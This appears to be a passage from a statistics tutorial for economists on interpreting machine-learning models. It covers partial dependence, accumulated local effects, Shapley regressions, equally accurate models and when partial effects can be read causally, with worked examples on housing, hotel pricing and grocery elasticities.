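| Smoothed XGBoost with the location–scale score | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Numerical difference with a quadratic score | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Sparse regression on basis functions | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Debiased, effect linear in income | 0.86 | 0.11 |
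| Ordinary least squares | 0.93 | 0.03 |

All five estimates are significantly positive, but the two linear ones are about twice as large as the others, which suggests that the slope varies with income. The least squares estimate has one of the smallest standard errors in the table, but on Klyne and Shah's reading it is the furthest from the truth. The non-linear estimates also differ from each other. The 95% intervals around 0.46 and 0.27 barely overlap, so the choice of estimator adds uncertainty that neither standard error includes.

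### Why a test for a zero effect needs assumptions

Economists usually want to test whether an effect differs from zero. Klyne and Shah point out that no test works for all distributions of the data when $Z$ is continuous, because any test that wrongly rejects a zero effect at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution, also detects a real effect at most 5% of the time.

Roughly, this is because no two observations share exactly the same value of a continuous $Z$. A sufficiently irregular function of $Z$ could therefore produce any apparent relationship between $X$ and $Y$ in a finite sample, even if $X$ had no effect. A useful test has to rule out such functions in advance.

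The conditions on convergence rates and smoothness exclude some possible relationships between the predictors and the outcome. The interpretation of the p-value therefore depends on these conditions, which cannot be fully checked with the data. Linear regression depends on stronger assumptions, since it excludes every relationship except a straight line.

### Shapley regressions and explainable boosting machines

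Two other approaches produce something that looks like a regression table or a plot with error bands. Shapley regressions, which Andreas Joseph of the Bank of England developed, can start from any flexible model. The other approach starts from an explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve per predictor and fits each curve with small boosted trees.

| | Shapley regression | Explainable boosting machine with intervals |
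|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about the data | No relevant variable is missing | No interactions, and each curve has a bounded slope |
| Assumptions about the learning | Predictions converge to the truth at every point, fast enough for the number of folds | The trees' cuts are independent of their leaf values, and the predictors' curves do not overlap too much |
| What it reports | A coefficient and a test for each predictor's Shapley component | A confidence interval for each curve at each point |

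Joseph (2019), in *From interpretability to inference*, splits each out-of-sample prediction into Shapley values and then regresses the actual outcome on them:

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k\,\phi_k(x_i) + \epsilon_i$$

The coefficient should be one if the model has learned the predictor's contribution correctly, and near zero if the component is only noise. *Parametric inference with universal function approximators* (2019), an earlier version of the same work, uses a one-sided test of the hypothesis that the component is only noise. In the garage example, the model found 88% of the price difference, so the coefficient would be about $1/0.88 = 1.14$. The regression can therefore reveal the bias that the bootstrap misses.

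The coefficient isn't a partial effect. It equals one whether the predictor raises or lowers prices, because $\phi_k$ already contains the sign and size of the effect. A star next to a variable in such a table means the model's use of that variable helps to explain the outcome.

Joseph's theory also requires the model's error to shrink as fast as a linear regression's, which seldom happens with flexible models. The proposed solution is to use more cross-fitting folds. With 10,000 observations and a model whose error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, the formula requires 101 folds. More folds make the results depend less on how the data were split, but going from ten folds to a hundred only enlarges each training sample from 90% to 99% of the data, so it probably does little to reduce the model's bias.

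Joseph applied the approach to a randomised experiment in which people read either a text or a graphical summary of a Bank of England policy announcement and then took a comprehension test. Most models gave estimates of the graphical version's average benefit similar to the linear regression's. Their estimates of how the benefit varied between people differed considerably. In some models, especially support vector machines, the estimated benefit rose with age and levelled off between 60 and 70.

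Inference is easier for explainable boosting machines because they have no interactions, so each predictor's curve is its partial dependence up to a constant. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, derive intervals for these curves without refitting the model. They change the boosting step so that the model is an average of its trees instead of a sum. As the number of trees grows, the fitted curve converges to a weighted sum of the training outcomes with calculable weights, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the noise times the Euclidean norm of the weight vector.

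The averaging also shrinks the curves. In one version of the algorithm with a learning rate of 1, the averaging halves them. The amount of shrinkage is known, unlike in ordinary boosting, so Fang and colleagues multiply the result by two. A second version avoids the shrinkage by leaving a predictor's own curve out of the residuals when fitting a new tree for it.

They compared the second version with the usual bootstrap on simulated data with 1,000 observations and no interactions, averaging over ten repetitions. The intervals are for the model as a whole, and their nominal coverage is 95%.

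| Predictors | Coverage, bootstrap | Coverage, new method | Width, bootstrap | Width, new method | Error, bootstrap | Error, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 2.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 3.07 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| 15 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 3.52 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 3.90 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The new intervals are accurate but five to seven times as wide, and the new model's prediction error is larger, by 72% with 20 predictors. A researcher would therefore have to give up some predictive accuracy to get reliable intervals. The experiment does not show whether the bootstrap's poor coverage comes from bias or understated variance.

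The additive form can also make predictions less accurate. On datasets with interactions, such as wine quality and air quality, both kinds of explainable boosting machine predicted worse than forests and ordinary boosting.

Fang and colleagues also assume that the predictors' density stays above some positive minimum everywhere on their range, whereas Klyne and Shah require it to fall to zero at the ends. A predictor that fits one theory therefore violates the other, so an economist should plot its distribution before choosing between them. Fang and colleagues' intervals are also for the height of a curve, whereas a partial effect is the difference between two heights. The errors in those heights are usually correlated, so the standard error of the effect can't be calculated from the two separate intervals alone.

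## Correlated predictors, interactions and equally accurate models

Even with millions of observations and small standard errors, a partial dependence curve can average away effects that run in opposite directions, rely on predictions for houses that do not exist, and differ between models that predict equally well.

### Opposite effects that cancel

Suppose a model predicts higher prices for old houses in the old town, where buyers like period buildings, and lower prices for old houses in the suburbs. The table gives its predicted prices, in thousands of euros, for four houses when we set their age to 20 years and then to 80.

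| House | Location | Age 20 | Age 80 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old town | 340 | 400 | +60 |
| 2 | Old town | 300 | 360 | +60 |
| 3 | Suburb | 260 | 200 | −60 |
| 4 | Suburb | 300 | 240 | −60 |
| Average | | 300 | 300 | 0 |

The partial dependence on age is 300 at both ages. This is correct as an average, and the average partial effect would also be about zero. But it would be wrong to conclude that age does not matter to the model, because age changes the prediction for every house.

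Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting the observations separately. An individual conditional expectation curve traces the prediction for observation $i$ as one predictor varies and its other predictors stay at their actual values:

$$\hat m\big(x_j,\, X_{-j}^{(i)}\big)$$

The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. If the model contains no interactions involving the predictor, the individual curves are parallel. Goldstein and colleagues also shift the curves to start from the same point, which makes it easier to see whether they diverge.

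One example uses data from a depression trial in which 156 patients received either cognitive therapy or paroxetine, an antidepressant. A Bayesian tree ensemble fitted to the patients' depression scores after 15 weeks had a flat partial dependence on treatment. For individual patients, however, the predicted difference between the treatments ranged from −3 to +3 points, and a difference of 3 points is clinically significant. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with paroxetine.

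Curves can also diverge because the model has fitted noise. To check for this, Goldstein and colleagues simulated 19 datasets in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone, refitted the model to each, and hid the real plot among the 19 simulated ones. The real plot was easy to find, though a viewer guessing at random would pick it only one time in 20.

The same test gave weaker evidence for an interaction in a neural network that predicted the quality of Portuguese white wines. In that model, a higher pH went with better scores for strong wines and worse scores for weak ones. The support vector machine that Scholbeck and colleagues fitted to Portuguese white wines showed the opposite pattern. Individual curves describe the fitted model, and another model may contain a different interaction.

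### Flats that do not exist

An individual curve varies one predictor over its whole range while holding the others fixed, so parts of it may describe homes that could not exist. The following example uses six flats, with prices in thousands of euros.

| Flat | Area (m²) | Rooms | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 | 150 |
| 2 | 60 | 2 | 150 |
| 3 | 100 | 4 | 300 |
| 4 | 140 | 5 | 300 |
| 5 | 160 | 5 | 500 |
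| 6 | 200 | 6 | 500 |

Two trees reproduce all six prices. One splits on rooms first. It predicts 150 for flats with up to three rooms, and for flats with more rooms it predicts 300 up to 150 m² and 500 above. The other splits on area first. It predicts 500 for every flat above 150 m², and for smaller flats it predicts 150 with up to three rooms and 300 with more.

No one-room flat in the data has 200 m². The rooms-first tree predicts a price of 150 for such a flat and the area-first tree predicts 500, because each tree returns the value of the leaf that the flat falls into.

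Partial dependence includes these predictions. When we set all six flats to 140 m², both trees give an average of 250. At 200 m², flats 1 and 2 become a one-room and a two-room flat of 200 m², and the average is 383 for the rooms-first tree and 500 for the area-first tree. The curve therefore rises by 133 for the rooms-first tree and 250 for the area-first tree, although both trees give the same prediction for every real flat.

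Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, found the same problem in forests. The simulated outcome depended on two predictors, which had a correlation of −0.9, and on their product. Two forests that differed only in how many predictors each split could choose from both explained 95.3% of the variance in the 2,000 training observations. Over a grid of predictor values that included the corners without data, the mean squared error was 336 for one forest and 133 for the other. A linear regression with the correct formula had an error of 0.04, because its formula also holds in those corners.

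*Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) shows that someone can deliberately alter a model so that its partial dependence curve is flat while almost all its predictions on real data stay the same. Guidelines for US state insurance regulators call for insurers to supply plots of this type when they set rates with tree-based models. A flat curve from an insurer is therefore weak evidence that its model ignores the predictor.

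### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, a paper later revised with Zhu, proposed a curve that avoids most of this extrapolation. It is called accumulated local effects. The method divides the predictor's range into intervals with edges $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_K$, usually with about the same number of observations in each. For every observation in an interval, it computes how much the prediction changes from the lower edge to the upper edge, with the observation's other predictors unchanged. It averages these changes within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right:

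$$\widehat{\text{ALE}}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{interval } k} \Big[\hat m\big(z_k, X_{-j}^{(i)}\big) - \hat m\big(z_{k-1}, X_{-j}^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of observations in interval $k$, and $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$.

For the six flats, take three intervals of two flats each. The first begins just below 30 m².

| Interval (m²) | Flats | Average change in prediction | Accumulated effect |
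|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 60 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 to 140 | 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 140 to 200 | 5 and 6 | 200 | 200 |

Flat 5, for example, has five rooms. Both trees predict 300 for it at 140 m² and 500 at 200 m², so its change is 200. The table is the same for both trees because the calculation never uses a prediction for a one-room flat of 200 m². Subtracting the average over the flats, 67, then moves the curve to −67 up to 140 m² and +133 at 200 m², but only the differences between points on the curve are meaningful.

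A simpler approach, which Friedman rejected, averages the predictions for flats that actually have about a given area. These averages rise by 350 between the smallest and the largest flats because the larger flats also have more rooms. Accumulated local effects avoid mixing in the effect of rooms by comparing predictions for the same flat at slightly different areas.

Apley tested accumulated local effects on 200 simulated observations of two nearly equal predictors. The outcome was $x_1 + x_2^2$, and the model was a tree with 100 leaves. Partial dependence was far too high for small values of $x_1$, because the tree overestimated the outcome where $x_1$ is small and $x_2$ is large. The accumulated local effects were close to the true line and parabola. Apley then fitted neural networks to 50 new datasets with some noise in the outcome. Accumulated local effects were close to the truth for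 every dataset, while partial dependence was useless for many of them.

The predictors in this test were strongly related, but they still varied a little independently of each other, which allowed the models to tell their effects apart.

### Whether an interaction belongs in the main effect

Grömping accepts that partial dependence extrapolates badly but considers accumulated local effects "defective" when correlated predictors interact. In the simulation with a correlation of −0.9, the true partial effect of $x_2$ is $-0.5 + 0.1\,x_1$, and $x_1$ averages 10, so the true partial dependence on $x_2$ has a slope of 0.5 everywhere. The accumulated effects curve has a slope of 0.86 at $x_2 = 40$ and 0.14 at $x_2 = 60$, because observations with a low $x_2$ tend to have a high $x_1$. This curve is nonlinear even though the outcome is linear in $x_2$ for each observation.

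Apley was aware of this behaviour and replied that, when interactions are strong, nobody should interpret main effects alone. For an economist, the choice depends on the quantity of interest. The slope of the accumulated effects at $x$ is the average partial effect among units that actually have the value $x$. Averaging it over the population gives

$$E\left[E\!\left(\frac{\partial m}{\partial x}\,\Big|\,X\right)\right] = E\left[\frac{\partial m}{\partial x}\right] = \theta$$

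which is the average partial effect. Partial dependence lacks this property, as the earlier example with $m = x^2 z$ and a correlation of 0.5 showed. The slope of the accumulated effects in that example is $x^2$, which averages 1 and so equals $\theta$. Accumulated effects therefore suit a question about how the existing population responds, while partial dependence suits a comparison that holds the mix of other characteristics constant along the whole curve.

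Grömping recommends keeping partial dependence but adding the individual curves, with a point on each for the observation's actual value. The points show where the curves have support in the data. If a predictor is strongly correlated or interacts strongly with another, Grömping suggests a stratified plot. The researcher groups the observations by the other predictor, computes a separate partial dependence curve for each group, and draws each curve only over the range of predictor values that occurs in its group.

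In the flat example, the groups could be flats with up to three rooms and flats with more. The first curve stays at 150 from 30 to 60 m². The second is 300 from 100 to 150 m² and 500 from 150 to 200 m². Both trees give these two curves.

Grömping used a forest to predict fuel economy from real data on 392 cars. Engine displacement and horsepower had a correlation of 0.90. Predicted fuel economy fell steeply as displacement rose among the fifth of cars with the lowest horsepower, but hardly changed among the fifth with the highest.

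Stratifying reduces extrapolation but does not correct a poor model. Grömping also drew a stratified plot for the worse of the two simulated forests, with four groups based on $x_1$. The curves rose with $x_2$ in three groups and fell slightly in the group with the lowest $x_1$. In the true formula, the effect of $x_2$ is positive whenever $x_1$ is above 5, as it is for nearly all observations even in that group.

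### When area and rooms always move together

Suppose a city has only two types of flat. Small flats have 60 m² and two rooms and cost €200,000, and large flats have 100 m² and four rooms and cost €300,000. One tree splits on area, another splits on rooms, and a forest averages their predictions.

| Model | Small flat | Large flat | 100 m² with two rooms | Effect of area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree that splits on area | 200 | 300 | 300 | 100 |
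| Tree that splits on rooms | 200 | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Forest | 200 | 300 | 250 | 50 |

All three models predict every real flat perfectly, but their partial dependence on area differs, rising by 100, 0 or 50. Test data from the same city cannot distinguish between the models.

Accumulated local effects do not solve this problem. The interval from 60 to 100 m² contains the large flats, which have four rooms. Moving one of them from 60 to 100 m² changes its prediction by 100 in the first tree, 0 in the second and 50 in the forest, as before. The method can avoid unrealistic combinations far from the data, such as a one-room flat of 200 m², but it still depends on the model being right about small changes in area with the number of rooms fixed, and these flats provide no evidence of what such a change does.

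The data determine the joint effect of moving from a small flat to a large one, which is 100 in every model. An economist could report that figure without dividing it between area and rooms.

A linear regression would reveal the problem, because it has no unique coefficients when the predictors are perfectly related. The debiased estimator also fails in that case, because it divides by the variance of area among flats with the same number of rooms, which is zero. If rooms instead explained 99% of the variance in area, the regression's standard error on area would be ten times as large as if the two were unrelated, with the same noise.

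With a forest, there is no such warning. If each tree splits once, on one randomly drawn predictor, about half the trees split on area. In a forest of 500 trees, the estimated effect would vary around 50 thousand euros from one refit to the next, with a standard deviation of only about 2.2 thousand. A bootstrap interval would be narrow, even though the estimate would still be a result of how the algorithm breaks ties.

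Rankings of predictors by importance have a similar weakness. According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), marginal and conditional measures often give drastically different results when predictors are highly correlated. For the tree that splits on area, a marginal measure shuffles area among all the flats, which makes the tree's predictions much worse, so area looks essential. A conditional measure shuffles area only among flats with the same number of rooms, and area looks irrelevant because the predictions don't change.

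Models of real house prices show the same instability. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, predicted house values in the American Housing Survey using the LASSO, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. When they refitted it on ten separate parts of the data, its accuracy was similar each time, but many predictors with a nonzero coefficient in one fit had a coefficient of zero in another. Correlated predictors such as floor area and the number of rooms can substitute for each other, so small differences in the data determine which one the LASSO keeps.

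Some of this variation is sampling error, since each fit used different houses. A forest would probably look steadier because it spreads its splits over the correlated predictors instead of choosing one, but its division of the effect between area and rooms would be no more reliable. Mullainathan and Spiess see prediction and parameter estimation as different problems, and regard machine learning as a tool for prediction.

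### Comparing many accurate models

Breiman called the existence of many different but equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. One response is to fit many models, keep the accurate ones, and compare their curves.

In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) compared the best model's partial dependence curve with those of similarly accurate models on 35 datasets. For each dataset, an automated system trained up to about 20 models, including forests, boosted trees, linear models and combinations of these. They kept the models whose error was within 5% of the lowest, averaged their partial dependence curves, and built a 95% band around the average by resampling the models. They then measured how much of the best model's curve lay inside the band.

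| Dataset | Models within 5% of the best | Share of the best model's curve inside the band |
|---|---|---|
| California housing | 6 of 13 | 27% |
| King County house sales | 5 of 16 | 41% |
| Miami housing | 8 of 18 | 47% |
| US wages, 1988 | 13 of 14 | 64% |

The share was below 70% in 15 of the 29 datasets that had enough models for a band. It tended to be lower when more of the models were close to the best (correlation −0.53). Cavus and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a larger set of good models contains more diverse explanations.

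Part of that pattern comes from how the band is built. It is an interval for the average curve, so it narrows as the number of models grows, even if the models disagree as much as before. With only two models, it stretches from one curve to the other and contains the best model's curve almost automatically. The five datasets with two models had shares between 96% and 100%. In a dataset on forest fires, 21 of 22 models were close to the best and the share was 14%, but the band was only 5.9 units wide on average, against a typical prediction error of 113. The low shares show that the best model's curve often differs from the average, but not by how much. A plot of every model's curve would show the size of the differences more directly.

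The average curve also depends on which models the system trains. In the city with two types of flat, the average effect of area over the two trees and the forest is 50. Adding two more models that split on rooms would lower it to 30, with no change in the data or accuracy.

Cavus, Biecek and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*, compared the curves of 100 random forests, each fitted to its own bootstrap sample of questionnaires from 34,646 adults in Brazil. The predicted risk of depression fell with age in every education group, and the risks of anxiety and depression both peaked between about 1 and 3 in the morning. The researchers describe the 100 forests as a set of near-best models, although they applied no accuracy threshold. Their bands measure sampling error and the instability of one algorithm. They acknowledge that resampling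 may miss rare but plausible models. A hundred forests fitted to the two types of flat would also give similar results, at about 50.

More generally, researchers can compare only the models they find. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore uses the term "empirical Rashomon set" for a collection of near-best models that particular training procedures can reach. For simpler models, *VAR* (2025) describes recent methods that list every near-best decision tree or every near-best generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per predictor. For the two types of flat, a complete list of one-split trees would include both the split on area and the split on rooms, showing that the effect of area could be 100 or 0.

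Even a complete list of equally accurate models covers only one type of model. A rule that adds 300 for a large area and subtracts 200 for having four rooms also predicts both prices correctly, but no tree with one split can represent it. The list would therefore give a range of 0 to 100 for the effect of a large area, when the data are equally consistent with 300.

Agreement between models is most informative when the models could easily have disagreed. If a linear regression, a forest and a neural network, each tuned separately, all give about the same slope, the slope is unlikely to be an artifact of one algorithm. An equally accurate model outside the comparison could still disagree, and all the models could share a bias from a variable that none of them includes. Disagreement is more conclusive, because two equally accurate models with clearly different slopes are enough to show that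 accuracy on those data cannot determine the slope. The researcher would then need flats with the same number of rooms but different areas, since more flats of the same two types would not help.

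## When a partial effect can be read as a cause

Even if every accurate model gave the same curve for floor area, the curve would only describe how prices differ between houses that are alike in the other predictors. An owner who plans an extension wants to know how changing one house's area would change its price. Causal inference theory gives the conditions under which that change equals the difference between houses.

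### Two formulas that look the same

Pearl writes $E[Y \mid do(x_S)]$ for the average outcome if someone set the predictor $X_S$ to $x_S$ for every unit. This can differ from the average among units that happen to have that value. Zhao and Hastie (2021), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, give the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to predict how long they studied. The prediction may be good, but giving a student extra points would not increase the hours they studied.

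In 1993 Pearl showed how to calculate $E[Y \mid do(x_S)]$ without an experiment, from data that include a suitable set of controls $C$. Zhao and Hastie noticed that this formula, the back-door adjustment, matches Friedman's partial dependence. Partial dependence is on the left and the back-door adjustment on the right:

$$v_S(x_S) = \int \hat m(x_S, x_C)\,dP(x_C) \qquad\qquad E[Y \mid do(x_S)] = \int m(x_S, x_C)\,dP(x_C)$$

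Both formulas set the predictor to one value for everybody and average over the controls. The left side uses the fitted model $\hat m$, and the right side uses the true regression function $m$. A partial dependence curve therefore estimates a causal effect if $\hat m$ is close to $m$ and the other predictors in the model are suitable controls.

Pearl defines "suitable" controls with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A back-door path connects the predictor to the outcome and begins with an arrow pointing into the predictor, usually from a common cause of the two. The controls must block every such path, and none of them may be an effect of the predictor.

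Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for a causal reading: a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the subject to draw a causal diagram, and a tool to display the result, such as partial dependence plots or individual curves. Software produces the plots, so the hard parts are the model and the diagram.

### A missing common cause

In a hypothetical city, a large house costs 100 thousand euros more than a small one in the same neighbourhood, and a good neighbourhood adds 150 thousand to the price of any house. Small houses in poor neighbourhoods cost 200 thousand. Good neighbourhoods contain 80% of the large houses and 20% of the small ones.

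| | Average price of small houses | Average price of large houses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same neighbourhood quality | 200 or 350 | 300 or 450 | 100 |
| Neighbourhood quality not recorded | 230 | 420 | 190 |

If the data omit neighbourhood quality, a tree ensemble learns average prices of 230 for small houses and 420 for large ones. These averages are correct, and more sales would only make them more precise. But an owner who enlarges a small house gains 100, not the 190 difference between the averages, because the house stays in the same neighbourhood. The other 90 arises because large houses tend to be in better neighbourhoods. Including a partial measure of quality, such as school test scores, would remove part of that 90.

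Data on the recorded variables cannot show whether a common cause is missing. Zhao and Hastie encounter this problem in a classic dataset on 506 areas around Boston, which economists first used to study what people would pay for clean air. Partial dependence curves from tree ensembles show that house prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxide pollution until it reaches about 0.67, and then drop. The curves are causal if pollution affects none of the other predictors, such as crime and the number of rooms, and if those predictors block every back-door path from pollution to price. Zhao and Hastie say that these assumptions rest on their judgement, and they leave open whether the drop is a real effect or reflects something unrecorded about the most polluted areas.

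### A control that is an effect of the predictor

Adding controls can also introduce bias. Imagine that people get degrees at random, and that half of graduates and half of non-graduates have high ability. All graduates get professional jobs, but only the high-ability non-graduates do. Hourly pay is 20 euros, plus 10 for a professional job, 5 for a degree and 10 for high ability.

| Group | Average ability premium | Average pay |
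|---|---|---|
| Degree, professional job | 5 | 40 |
| No degree, professional job | 10 | 40 |
| No degree, other job | 0 | 20 |

Graduates earn 40 on average and the others earn 30, so a degree raises pay by 10. Half of that gain is the degree's own premium, and the other half comes from the better chance of a professional job. If the researcher records occupation but not ability, a tree splits on occupation, which separates workers earning 40 from those earning 20, and a further split on the degree does not improve the fit. The model predicts pay better than one without occupation, but its partial dependence on the degree is flat.

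The effect of a degree with occupation held fixed is 5, so the zero does not measure that effect either. Within professional jobs, the model compares graduates of average ability with non-graduates who are all highly able. Economists call occupation a bad control here. It is a collider, meaning that both the degree and ability affect it, and holding it fixed creates a link between them that does not exist in the population.

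In other cases, holding fixed a variable that the predictor affects answers a different but legitimate question. In the Boston data, house prices are higher farther from the employment centres. Zhao and Hastie treat this as the total effect of distance, which includes its effect through variables such as crime. When they hold the other attributes fixed in a random forest, prices are instead higher closer to the centres, though substantially so only very near them. This is the direct effect of distance if the causal diagram is right.

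A single model rarely gives causal curves for all its predictors, because the right controls for one can be the wrong controls for another. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026) treats each variable in turn as the cause and uses the rest as controls. It warns that the estimates may be biased for this reason and uses them as only one signal among many. Plotting partial dependence for every column of a table carries the same risk.

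### Combinations that the data do not contain

A bank charges applicants with poor credit scores 12% interest, and 10% of them default. It charges applicants with good scores 6%, and 2% of them default. A regulator wants to know how many applicants with poor scores would default at 6%.

A tree that splits on the credit score gives 10% and one that splits on the interest rate gives 2%, although both fit the data perfectly, like the trees for flats in the previous section. Even if the controls are complete and the diagram is correct, the back-door formula requires the value of $m$ at a combination of credit score and interest rate that the bank never offered.

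### A fit that is wrong for the predictor of interest

An accurate model can still misestimate the effect of one predictor, as the simulations with smooth trees showed. If pollution accounts for 1% of the variance in house prices, a model that ignores it loses only about one percentage point of $R^2$.

Comparing algorithms can reveal errors in an estimated partial effect. In the Boston housing data, Zhao and Hastie found that the curve from one ensemble, Bayesian additive regression trees, behaved oddly at pollution levels between 0.6 and 0.7, while the curves from a random forest and gradient boosting did not. They also used the three algorithms to predict the fuel economy of 398 car models. All three gave acceleration a small effect, but the direction of the effect differed between them. A causal diagram cannot show which direction is right, because all three models use the same controls.

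### Prices that respond to demand

Economists want the causal effect of price more often than that of any other predictor, and sellers set prices with demand in mind. For example, a hotel can sell $100 - 0.5p$ rooms at a price of $p$ euros on a quiet night and $160 - 0.5p$ on a busy one. Raising the price by one euro reduces bookings by half a room on any night. The manager knows which nights are busy and charges more for them. The researcher has data on four equally common kinds of night but does not know which nights were busy.

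| Night | Demand (unrecorded) | Price | Rooms sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quiet | 80 | 60 |
| 2 | Quiet | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | Busy | 100 | 110 |
| 4 | Busy | 120 | 100 |

The average number of rooms sold is 60 at 80 euros, 80 at 100 euros and 100 at 120 euros. A tree ensemble trained on price learns these averages, so it predicts one more room sold for each extra euro. The causal effect is −0.5 rooms per euro. A manager who relied on the model and charged 120 euros on a quiet night would sell 40 rooms instead of the predicted 100.

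Better prediction does not fix this. Data from more nights would confirm the three averages, and a more flexible algorithm would not help, because no function of price alone predicts better. If the model also includes the evening's takings at the hotel bar, which are proportional to the number of guests, the share of variance explained rises from 31% to 100%. But the partial effect of price becomes zero, because the number of rooms sold can already be worked out from the takings.

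Adding a record of which nights were busy would also raise the share to 100%. The ensemble would then compare 60 with 50 on quiet nights and 110 with 100 on busy ones, and find the correct −0.5. Both additions make the predictions perfect, so a test of accuracy cannot show which one is useful and which is harmful.

In *The Perils of Applying AI Prediction to Complex Decisions*, an interview with Klotz, the Stanford economist Susan Athey explains that historical hotel data can suggest that higher prices fill rooms, because hotels raise prices when they are likely to sell out. She says more data of this kind doesn't solve the problem.

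*Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* found this pattern in about 60,000 bookings at nine European hotels. With many controls for season and weekday, the estimated effect of price on bookings was often positive or very small. Some of the negative estimates implied profit margins of 100% to 200% of the price. The regressions were linear, but a tree ensemble with the same predictors would have the same problem.

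The study solved this problem by controlling for the price that software recommended for each room. The software used bookings, weather, local events and competitors' prices, so two nights with the same recommendation had similar demand. Managers followed the recommendations closely but late, partly because they updated prices only on certain weekdays. Any remaining difference in price between those nights therefore came largely from the manager's delay. With this control, higher prices reduced bookings, and the median hotel's implied margin was about 55% of the price.

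As a check, the study compared bookings just before and after managers accepted a whole week of recommendations at once. Raising the price by one euro reduced bookings by about 1.2%. When the comparison included every week-long price update, whether or not the new prices matched the recommendations, the estimated effect of price turned positive again.

### What an instrument or an experiment adds

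An instrument is a variable that changes the price but affects sales only through the price. Suppose the hotel in the example pays a laundry surcharge on nights 2 and 4, which were chosen without regard to demand, and therefore adds 20 euros to the room price on those nights.

| | Average price | Average rooms sold |
|---|---|---|
| Nights with the surcharge (2 and 4) | 110 | 75 |
| Nights without it (1 and 3) | 90 | 85 |

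The surcharge raises the price by 20 euros and reduces sales by 10 rooms, so each extra euro reduces sales by half a room. This is the true effect, and the researcher can calculate it without knowing which nights were busy. The calculation uses the same four nights as the tree ensemble, but only the price variation unrelated to demand.

The correction can be large in real markets. *Identification and Estimation of Demand Models with Endogenous Product Entry and Exit* (2023) estimates a model of airline demand with ordinary least squares and then with two-stage least squares, the standard linear method with instruments. The median price elasticity went from −1.03 to −2.30, and the implied margin fell from 97% of the price to 43%.

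Flexible methods can use instruments too. *BGM-IV* (2026) tested a Bayesian generative model, which is not a tree ensemble, on simulated airline ticket sales in which a hidden demand shock moved both prices and sales. With 1,000 observations, the model's squared error was 58% to 63% lower than the best competing method's. The simulation supplied a valid instrument, a cost that affected demand only through the price. Valid instruments are harder to find in practice. The hotel study tried the prices of hotels in other regions as instruments, but its estimated price effects were mostly positive, probably because good weather and other demand shocks reach many regions at once.

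An experiment creates the variation by design. *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities* (Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos, 2024) reports an experiment run with a grocery chain in the American Midwest, which randomised the prices of 409 products in 82 stores. Each new price was the previous one multiplied by a random number, at first between about 0.8 and 1.2. The other 34 stores set prices as usual.

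| Stores | Average elasticity before the experiment | Average elasticity during the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised prices | −2.05 | −0.34 |
| Usual prices | −1.63 | −1.97 |

A 10% price increase reduced sales by about 3.4% when prices were set at random, compared with about 20% in estimates from ordinary prices. Bray and colleagues tried to reproduce the experimental figure from ordinary prices by controlling for promotions and using four kinds of instrument, including wholesale prices and the chain's prices elsewhere. None of these methods convincingly closed the gap.

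Unlike in the hotel example, estimates from ordinary prices overstated how sensitive grocery shoppers were to price, perhaps because stores offer discounts when demand is already rising. A researcher therefore cannot assume that ignoring demand always biases the estimate in the same direction.

The size of the gap remains in dispute. An elasticity of −0.34 means that the stores could have raised prices and earned more, which is odd for a profit-seeking chain. Roemheld, reviewing the 2026 version, *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, objects that the implied profit opportunities far exceed the industry's observed margins. An anonymous reviewer suggests that part of the gap may come from a restrictive functional form rather than from confounding. A tree ensemble could help with the functional form, because it does not impose one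 elasticity at all prices. If prices are set at random and every other predictor was fixed before the price, the ensemble's partial dependence on price is also a causal curve, apart from errors in the fit.

### A small shift for everyone

Many policies do not set one value for everybody but change a variable slightly from wherever it already is, such as a tax increase of one percentage point. Rothenhäusler and Yu (2019), in *Incremental Causal Effects*, show that the average partial effect describes this kind of change. If $Y(x)$ is the outcome that a unit would have with the predictor at $x$, then under their assumptions

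$$\theta = \lim_{\delta \to 0} \frac{E[Y(X+\delta) - Y(X)]}{\delta}$$

The usual assumption is ignorability, which means that among units with the same controls, the predictor's value is unrelated to the outcomes those units would have at each possible value. The hotel example violates this assumption because the manager charges more on nights when more guests would come at any given price.

Rothenhäusler and Yu show that a weaker, local version is enough for small shifts. Near each observed value, the hidden variable may influence either the predictor or the average outcome, but not both. They also require only that there be units with similar values of the predictor, instead of requiring every combination of values to occur.

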